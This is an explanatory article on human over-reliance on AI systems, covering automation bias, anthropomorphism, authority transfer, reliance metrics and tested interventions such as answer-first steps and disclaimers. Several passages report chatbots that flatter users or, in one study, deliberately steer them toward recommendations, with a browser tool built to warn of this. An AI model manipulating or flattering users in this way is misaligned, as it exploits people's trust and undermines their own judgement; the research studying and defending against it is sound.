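# How machine-learning teams can reduce over-reliance on AI systems and the tendency to treat them as human

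## Three human tendencies and how to measure them

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers were studying the same problem with cockpit automation by the early 1990s. It now concerns anyone who works with software that recommends, drafts, classifies or acts, such as a radiologist reading a scan, a programmer accepting suggested code, or someone asking a chatbot how to answer a difficult message. Three tendencies contribute to it: people treat the systems as human, follow their output without checking it, and let the systems make decisions for them.

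Anything that discourages people from using an AI system also reduces the number of wrong outputs they accept, so a fall in over-reliance is by itself weak evidence that an intervention works. Teams need to know whether the intervention helps people tell good output from bad or only makes them use the system less.

### Anthropomorphism, automation bias and authority transfer

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human properties, such as understanding, feeling or intention, to a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during early testing of the voice mode of GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers noticed users telling it things like "This is our last day together". Human-like cues are features that invite anthropomorphism, such as a synthetic voice, a name, the word "I" or expressions of sympathy.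 Because the attribution happens in the user, a team that removes these cues still has to test whether users think of the system differently.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. Tesla's Autopilot steers a car while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried the feature in 2016 and grew so comfortable that he kept "blowing by exits" while busy with emails and calls. Within weeks came the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot. The driver had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts, and the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Nobody has to think of a car as a person to stop watching the road. (The European Union's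 AI Act names this tendency, in a duty to make the overseers of high-risk systems aware of it.)

Authority transfer happens when a person or organisation lets a system's output settle a decision that belonged to a human. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Some users asked "what should I say" and "give me the script" over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send the resulting romantic messages word for word. A few later expressed regret, including in the remark "it wasn't me". Severe cases of the patterns the researchers looked for occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers could mostly see only the chats, so their rates measure the potential for harm, not what people did afterwards.

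A person can show one of the three tendencies without the others. Someone may thank a chatbot warmly and still check every figure, or defer to a system they do not trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many did not find the tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of the decision. Doctors who want to prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, face similar pressure because it may flag them as overprescribers, which can damage their reputation and even lead to the loss of their licence. Both cases are authority transfer, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not count either as automation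 bias. Explaining the software's error rate to these judges and doctors would change little.

One tendency can also lead to another. People who credit ChatGPT with more intelligence tend to take more of its advice, although this is only a correlation. Someone who takes advice without checking it has in effect let the system decide, and if everyone in an organisation does this, humans make its decisions in name only. This happened at the UK Post Office with a faulty accounting system that involved no AI. Kahn and colleagues recount that the people relying on the system accepted its figures despite substantial contrary evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The reverse can also happen, because people under pressure to defer to a system may gradually stop evaluating its output.

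### How automation bias shows itself

An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong output. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist for an engine fire recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots followed the recommendation even though the cockpit instruments contradicted it, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows. Errors of omission are harder to catch in review, because a reviewer can check every item the software flags and never open the file that contains the mistake.

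Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias by how the person handles contrary evidence. The bias is weak if the person never looks at the available evidence, and strong if the person sees that the evidence contradicts the system but defers to the system anyway.

A 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues has been used to illustrate weak bias. In it, 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3% compared with no software advice, partly because the students consulted less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, has been used to illustrate strong bias. Across 560 estimates made with AI help, the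 experts abandoned their independent judgement for a conflicting AI figure 67 times. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of the 560. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so the experts who switched may have been unsure and sensibly deferring to a usually accurate system. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is well placed depends on how the system performs, not on how the user feels. But 29 of the 67 switches helped, and a policy of deferring can't be judged by its failures alone. Better evidence comes from a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Among players who had privately judged their partner "very likely" to let them down, 6% cooperated when they received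 no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

The two forms need different remedies. Putting the source document next to the AI's summary may help a user who never opened the document. A user who has read the document and still prefers the summary needs a reason to doubt the system in that particular case.

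### Why people do it

Checking AI output takes effort, and people try to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The effect of friction, meaning any added effort or delay between an output and its use, therefore depends on where it is placed. An extra click before accepting an answer may usefully slow people down, but if the click is needed to correct an answer, it becomes easier to leave the error in place.

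Using a system that is usually right has a similar effect, because most checks find no errors. A system's reputation can have this effect even before people use it. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human assistant. Explaining to participants why the aid might err increased their trust in it, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did. People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists have documented "algorithm aversion", in which users who see a system fail then reject its advice even where it outperforms them.

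Fluent language is the newer factor. People ordinarily hear sentences from other people and assume there is belief and understanding behind them, and Freire and colleagues argue that knowing a machine produced the words may not stop this habit. How far fluency causes over-reliance remains unsettled. Freire and colleagues cite three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice lowered accuracy below that of people working without AI, and consulting the assistant raised confidence even when it led to wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave did not vary human-like cues, so the experiments show that people deferred to a chatbot, not that its human-like manner caused them to.

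### Counting both kinds of mistake

Take decisions with a right answer, in which a person sees the AI's output and accepts or rejects it. Two shares describe the result:

- Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Appropriate reliance means that over-reliance and under-reliance are both low. The two have to be measured separately, and a questionnaire about trust can't replace either measurement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance.

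An invented example shows what a team can overlook without the missing number. A user makes 200 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 160 times and wrong 40 times. The team then adds friction, such as a mandatory wait and a confirmation box, and the user makes 200 comparable decisions.

| | Before friction | After friction |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 160 | 150 | 130 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 24 | 16 |
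| Over-reliance | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 16 ÷ 40 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 10 ÷ 160 = 6.25% | 30 ÷ 160 = 18.75% |
| Final accuracy | (150 + 16) ÷ 200 = 83% | (130 + 24) ÷ 200 = 77% |

A team that tracked only over-reliance would report that it fell by a third. But the friction led the user to reject twenty more right outputs as well as eight more wrong ones. The user now makes 46 mistakes instead of 34 and is less accurate than the AI alone, which is right 80% of the time.

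Signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, separately measures how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones and how much they lean towards accepting or rejecting outputs in general. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and the same arithmetic works on all 200 decisions here. Let H be the share of right outputs accepted and F the share of wrong outputs accepted, and let z convert a share into its point on the standard normal curve. The ability to tell right from wrong is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The general leaning is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. In the example, c moves from −0.89 to −0.32 and d′ falls from 1.28 to 1.14, so the user became much less inclined to accept outputs and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework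 for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related distinction between the payoff people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom and the payoff they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

Wariness can still be useful. The friction in the example was worth having if accepting a wrong output does more than two and a half times (20 ÷ 8) as much harm as rejecting a right one, as might well be the case in a hospital pharmacy. If the AI were worse, with 50% accuracy, the same two pairs of rates would mean that the friction raised the user's final accuracy from about 67% to 71%.

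Real experiments show the same trade-off. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared several roles for an AI in decision support. Casting the AI as a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Plain recommendations did the reverse. Only an "Analyzer" role reduced both, and only when the AI performed badly. Under-reliance can also be the larger problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with two AIs available. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right.

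Those two percentages use a stricter way of counting. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and changes it to follow wrong advice, because a person who agrees with wrong advice might have given the same answer unaided. If the user in the example had reached the same wrong answer alone in 10 of the 24 cases, the strict method would count only the other 14 as over-reliance. The simple formulas need no first answer, so a team can apply them to ordinary use wherever it later learns which outputs were right. The strict formulas require asking people for their own answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an answer, so it may change the behaviour being measured. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer and 20 used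 novices, conditions unlike those of a professional with a chatbot open all day. Both methods also assume that an output is either right or wrong, but a drafted report can be partly both.

### What a team controls

Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. For a team working with a language model, the technical design consists of the model and its interface.

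The model's behaviour includes how often it errs and how readily it flatters. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so user ratings are a poor guide to this behaviour. The interface determines which human-like cues people encounter, where the evidence appears, how much work a correction takes and what form the output takes. The form matters because automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis.

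The workflow covers who reviews, how much time they have, and what happens to someone who overrides the system. The US Army leaned towards trusting the machine when it organised its Patriot missile system, while the Navy leaned towards trusting the human operator when it used its AEGIS combat system. Training covers what users know before they start, and a team can easily leave it out. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to keep drivers more attentive, it sent a software update with more prominent alerts and a text summary that owners could skip, but no training. By April 2024 the US road-safety regulator had opened a new investigation that covered the update.

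## Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing came to AI design from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often know enough to get the case right but reason badly from the information they have. Medical educators have tried courses about bias, which aim to improve later decisions, and steps that interrupt a doctor at the moment of deciding, such as a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a request to rule out one alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which the interruptions improved diagnosis more than the courses did.

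AI interfaces use four main versions of such a step:

- Answer first: people commit to their own answer, then see the AI's and may change their mind.
- Wait: the AI's answer appears only after a delay, which gives people time to form a view.
- Ask for it: the AI's answer stays hidden until people click to see it.
- Say why it might be wrong: people have to name a weakness or an assumption in the output before they can use it.

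All four respond to the same habit. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly, seldom weighing each recommendation and its explanation. A step that gets them to think about the particular case should help them notice when the AI is wrong, ideally without making them less ready to accept its right answers.

### The 2021 experiment

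Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three versions on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

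Each participant worked under two conditions in turn. In some conditions, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In others, participants first had to answer alone, wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, or click to see the suggestion. One condition had no AI.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
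| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best swap made, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best swap made when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong swap accepted | – | 30% | 26% |

Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48% on the choice of what to remove. On the complete swap it fell from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The three forcing steps worked about equally well. But when the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these steps still did much worse than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve.

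Overall accuracy stayed level because the forcing steps helped people when the AI was wrong but made them do worse when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report the loss separately, but their averages imply it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people who saw its suggestion at once must have removed the right ingredient in about (56 − ¼ × 8) ÷ ¾ = 72% of the cases where the AI was right. With a forcing step, the figure is (57 − ¼ × 27) ÷ ¾ = 67%. If these shares stand for right outputs accepted, d′, the measure of how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, while the general leaning c moves from −0.47 to −0.19. The forcing steps seem to have made people more sceptical of all the suggestions and slightly better at picking out the wrong ones. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and the gain in d′ could be chance.

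Average ratings differed little between interfaces, although the experiment is also known for the finding that people disliked the interfaces that worked best. That finding is a correlation across participants, who did better when the AI was wrong with interfaces that they liked and trusted less. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 when the AI's answer appeared at once and 3.62 with a forcing step, and trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was significant. Only perceived complexity clearly rose, from 2.64 to 2.95. Mild dislike may matter more in a product than in a paid 15-minute task, because users can switch to a tool that doesn't make them wait.

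### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

Picking ingredients is far from professional work, but a randomised study has also tested the answer-first step on physicians. The study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. All the figures here come from Neely's (2026) account of it, *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

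One group of physicians judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve performance. In the final block, the AI was always wrong and the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians who answered first scored 52% in that block, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

If answering first worked as intended, it should have helped most in that block. Every AI output there was wrong, so added scepticism could only raise accuracy. The 13-point gap is still weak evidence that answering first does harm. The average of 52% and 65% is close to the overall 58%, which suggests two groups of similar size, or about two dozen physicians each. Neely gives no confidence interval, and chance could explain much of a difference this size between such small groups. It is safer to conclude only that answering first brought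 no visible benefit in this block.

The physicians also rarely noticed that the system was failing. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. A doctor who is unsure about heart sounds can take each disagreement with the AI as their own mistake instead of growing suspicious of the system.

Neely reports several limits of the study. It was a laboratory task on one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The researchers call their results initial evidence. Experienced cardiologists might have made better use of their first answers, but a system that deteriorates over months would probably be harder to catch than one that fails within an hour or so. The mismatched cues may have impaired the physicians' own judgement as well as their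 ability to check the AI.

### AI as first or second opinion

In a trial where the AI performed well, physicians who answered first improved after seeing its answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases based on real patients, along with a version of the language model GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. They assigned 27 physicians to consult the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own assessment using ordinary resources such as medical databases or Google, then pasted it into the AI together with the case. The AI returned its own assessment and a comparison of the two, and the physicians could then revise their answers. Graders who did not know where each answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale.

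The physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after the AI's second opinion. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a three-point difference that could be due to chance (95% interval, −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval, 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), citing the trial's 2026 publication in *AI Consilium*, also note that the physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

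Among the physicians who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. A step that made the physicians defend their first answers more stubbornly would have prevented some of those 52 improvements. The trial scored the quality of the final answers, not the share of wrong AI outputs that physicians accepted, so it can't show whether answering first protects them from bad advice.

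The trial also exposed a fault that other teams could easily repeat. The instructions told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's assessment, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that the assessment influenced its analysis anyway. When that happens, agreement between the two is little evidence that either is right. The simplest remedy is to give the model only the case, store its answer, and bring in the person's answer afterwards.

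Answering first may also affect whether physicians treat the AI as human. Physicians in that group more often wrote to the AI as if to a colleague, with remarks like "Yes, that is a great thought". The researchers found this by reading the transcripts afterwards, and the cause may be the conversational comparison of the two opinions more than the order of the answers. Still, presenting the AI as a second doctor in the interface gives people a reason to treat it as a colleague.

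### Biased advice and tumour-cell estimates

Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested forcing in a larger experiment on psychiatric emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 participants' judgements of violence risk, and the steps failed particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

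In an earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When a similarly biased system flagged features of the case without making a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

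These participants could judge the cases fairly without help, yet the recommendations swayed them. This may be because bias is a pattern across many cases. Sending the police to one emergency can look defensible, so people who compare their own answer with the AI's may see a reasonable difference of opinion rather than an error. If so, changing the form of the output would help more than adding a pause before it. This explanation fits the two experiments, but neither tested it directly.

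*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the pathology experiment with the 38 harmful switches, sometimes comes up in discussions of answering first, but it did not test a step that forces people to do so. The experts judged the same 20 images first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's figure in view. Their first estimates served as a baseline, and no comparison group used a forcing step. The 7% rate of right-to-wrong changes therefore measures the problem that a forcing step would have to solve. It falls within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other branches of medicine.

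The experiment also provides a way to measure reliance when the answer is a number and people can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. The weight of advice is (F − I) ÷ (A − I), where I is the person's own estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. People who receive advice typically move about 30% of the way towards it, and general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. Rosbach and colleagues used a related regression and found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. The AI's figure influenced experts more under time pressure. Experts with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

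### Questions about an AI's plan

Answering first is hard to apply to a chatbot's longer outputs, because few people want to write a whole report before seeing the AI's version. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing steps to the plans that many AI tools now show before or alongside finished work. In their experiment, 214 people worked on writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and participants in three of the four groups answered short questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to reason about what would change if a key step were different, and a third did both.

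The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions brought no additional benefit and may have made matters worse. But participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a team that chose between the two questions by a user survey would have picked the less effective one. Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to effectiveness in the meal experiment.

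This is also the closest any of these studies comes to testing the effect of asking people why an output might be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues say the 2021 meal experiment asked people this, but none of its three forcing steps did. A team that adopts the assumptions question should count the good drafts people reject as well as the bad ones they accept, since a question that directs attention to weaknesses could lead people to reject more good drafts as well as more bad ones.

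Requiring a written reply may also make a warning less effective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that watches a chatbot conversation and warns the user when the chatbot appears to be manipulating them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them at set points. Without the tool, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the right moment lowered this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other results. With only 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the writing.

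### What could explain the different results

How much answering first helps depends largely on how well people can judge the case without help. Suppose a physician alone is right in 75 of 100 cases and the AI in 87, figures borrowed from the average scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the AI is right in about 22 cases and only the physician in about 10. However their mistakes overlap, the first number exceeds the second by 12, the difference in accuracy. A physician who kept every first answer would therefore give up 22 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones. To benefit from answering first, they have to keep their answer in the 10 cases where only they are right. If the AI were right only half the time, keeping every first answer would avoid about 38 wrong answers and give up about 12 right ones.

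The meal experiment fits this arithmetic. Participants alone found the right ingredient 42% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, so general scepticism was bound to reduce their accuracy. Their small improvement in telling right suggestions from wrong ones only made up for that loss. The final block of the heart-sound study is harder to explain this way, because keeping a first answer can't hurt accuracy when the AI is always wrong. Perhaps the mismatched cues led physicians to wrong first answers, which the AI then seemed to confirm by making the same mistake. The difference between the groups may also have been due to chance.

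According to Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, someone who has already answered is anchored in that answer when they read the AI's, and has to work backwards from the AI's conclusion to see whether it makes sense. A poor first answer could therefore do damage. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the result in clinics, where physicians often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions. Anchoring is useful when the first answer is good, but novices may defend a guess even when they have little basis for it.

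The studies most often mention need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, as an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with a short questionnaire and split participants at the median score. Forcing steps reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57% in the upper half and from 50% to 37% in the lower half, where the reduction was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think hard, and the violence-risk result points the same way. But reductions of 20 and 13 points are not far apart, and finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't establish that forcing affected the groups differently. The trait probably matters somewhat, but it is not a good basis for giving different employees different interfaces.

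Time pressure may lower the quality of the first answer. The pathology experts relied on the AI more when they had to hurry, and people in a hurry may give their first answer little thought before looking at the AI's. Everett and colleagues told their physicians to put quality ahead of the number of cases, and the average case took more than ten minutes. Few clinics allow that much time. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful oversight by clinicians: time to assess the system's output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Asking clinicians to answer first does not by itself provide any of these.

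Repetition is the least studied of the possible explanations. Participants in the meal experiment answered 12 scored questions with each interface, and physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues completed three or four cases each. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that most evidence for forcing comes from such isolated decisions, and that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. *Who Does What?*, which classifies the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing worsens automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Someone who has to answer first fifty times a day can learn to enter whatever is quickest, and those answers will still be recorded as independent judgements.

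### When to use an answer-first step

The case for answering before seeing the AI's answer is strongest when the decision has a short answer, the person is about as accurate as the AI or better on that kind of case, and accepting a wrong output would be much more harmful than rejecting a right one. A specialist reading a difficult scan may meet these conditions, but a junior employee who consults the AI because they don't know the answer does not, and would be better served by evidence they can check. If the concern is bias across groups of people, the emergency experiments support using flags rather than recommendations. For plans and drafts, asking users a single question about assumptions has better support than asking them to write their own version.

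Before it builds anything, the team should measure how accurate its users are without the AI. A few hundred past cases with known outcomes are enough for a first estimate. The team should compare the users' accuracy with the AI's for each type of case, because a user who is worse than the AI overall may be better on the rare cases where it fails. The team can then introduce the step for a randomly chosen half of the users and compare over-reliance, under-reliance and final accuracy between the two halves. If over-reliance falls but d′ does not rise, the step has only made people use the system less. The comparison should run for weeks to capture what users do once the step is routine.

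In the one trial here that measured time, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, or about 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds. The proportional increase could be much larger for short decisions, because a person who would otherwise glance at the AI's answer has to do the whole task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the small share of cases in which it is likely to improve the decision, for instance when the AI is uncertain. This limits the delay and makes the step less likely to become routine. But choosing cases by the AI's uncertainty misses its confident mistakes, so a team that does this should also include some cases at random.

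Collecting users' first answers can help an organisation detect a failing AI system, even if it improves no individual decision. According to Neely, the heart-sound researchers look to organisations to detect such failures because they can watch for patterns over thousands of decisions that no single reviewer sees. If users and the AI have disagreed on 15% of cases for a year and the figure climbs to 25% within a month, the system, the cases or the users have changed, and someone can investigate before any user becomes suspicious. The team needs first answers from only a sample of cases, as long as users take them seriously.

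## Disclaimers, confidence labels and highlighted uncertainty

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer requires effort from them on every case. Reading a notice that the AI can make mistakes takes almost none, and chatbots such as ChatGPT display one permanently. Other interfaces show the system's confidence through a percentage, coloured words or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and some systems withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. People can't use a notice that is the same on every answer to identify which answers are wrong. They could use an indicator that varies between answers, if it reflects how likely each answer is to be wrong.

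### Three interventions in one experiment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions on 400 online workers. Each participant answered two hard logic questions adapted from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and of jellybeans in another. They answered alone, read advice that GPT-4o had generated beforehand, and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus. The researchers made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong, so its error rate did not reflect GPT-4o's own.

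One group read plain advice. The disclaimer group read the same advice followed by a fixed one-sentence instruction to verify the information because the AI might not have their full context. The highlighting group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group received advice that implied an answer without stating it. For the logic questions, the advice gave reasons for an option but didn't name it. For the jars, the researchers removed the final step of the calculation, so participants had to do it themselves.

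| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Logic: right advice rejected | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars: moved towards bad advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%* |
| Jars: did not move towards good advice | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33%* |
| Jars: adopted bad advice in full | 32% | 21%* | 23% | 33% |
| Jars: did not adopt good advice in full | 53% | 61% | 70%* | 66% |

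An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice. The shares cover only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice, because someone who already agrees has no choice to make. In the jar task, advice counted as good if it would have improved the participant's own estimate.

On the logic questions, highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 points and implied answers cut it by 19. People in both groups also rejected more right advice, although those increases could be due to chance. The measure d′ shows how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the shares give about 0.26 for plain advice, 0.36 for highlighting and 0.53 for implied answers. The general leaning, c, moves from −0.28 with plain advice to slightly above zero in both groups, so participants went from favouring the advice to mildly distrusting it. Highlighting seems to have had little effect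 beyond this shift towards distrust.

The disclaimer did better on these questions. Over-reliance fell by 12 points and under-reliance by 5, though neither fall was significant by itself, and d′ rose to about 0.70. What Bo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance ratio did rise significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). It is the share of right advice followed divided by the share of wrong advice followed. This is weak evidence, because the paper compares the interventions with plain advice on 36 such measures, and a few would reach significance by chance. The ratio can also rise when people just become more sceptical. If the highlighting group had only become less willing to follow advice, with d′ staying at 0.26, its ratio would still have risen to about 1.26.

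The disclaimer did not have the same advantage in the jar task. Fewer people fully adopted bad estimates, but fewer adopted good ones too, and only the drop for bad estimates was significant. Implied answers reduced reliance on both good and bad advice by more. The share of participants who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, while the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. d′ was therefore roughly 0.3 with or without the intervention.

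This is why Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. Across all groups, participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either their own answer or the advice was right.

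The researchers suggest that people who are satisfied with their own estimate may not make the effort to finish a calculation just to learn the AI's answer, and so discard good advice along with bad. In the jar task, people whose advice only implied an answer spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to their first attempt, as people given plain advice. Highlighting also took extra time, and it is easy to misread because the colours mark uncertainty about the next word, not about whether the claim is true. A model may give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities when the fact in the sentence is not in doubt, and it may give a wrong number a high probability.

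Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Within individual groups, this difference was significant only for highlighting, which was meant to convey uncertainty. The disclaimer did better here too, since among people who switched to the AI's answer, confidence rose less when that answer was wrong. On the jar task, only implied answers made confidence match the quality of the decision more closely. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

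The study's design limits what a team can conclude from the disclaimer's success. Participants had agreed not to consult outside sources, so they couldn't verify anything as the disclaimer asked. At most they could reread the question. They saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade as people get used to it. Everyone had also answered on their own first, which is already a forcing step. The count of over-reliance includes people who switched from one wrong answer to another. Since 64% of first answers were wrong, many of the counted switches did not lower accuracy.

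### Warnings about the system as a whole

Other tests of general warnings have been less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle plausible but false AI answers. In one, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its advice when working on diagnoses. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. But in a third, people who were given descriptions of where an AI tended to fail caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately across three kinds of task.

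Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, and point out that most studies measure only the last. A general warning is meant to make users doubt answers, but if they doubt every answer equally, it doesn't help them choose which ones to check. A specific warning, such as "This assistant often misreads dates in scanned contracts", does help with that choice.

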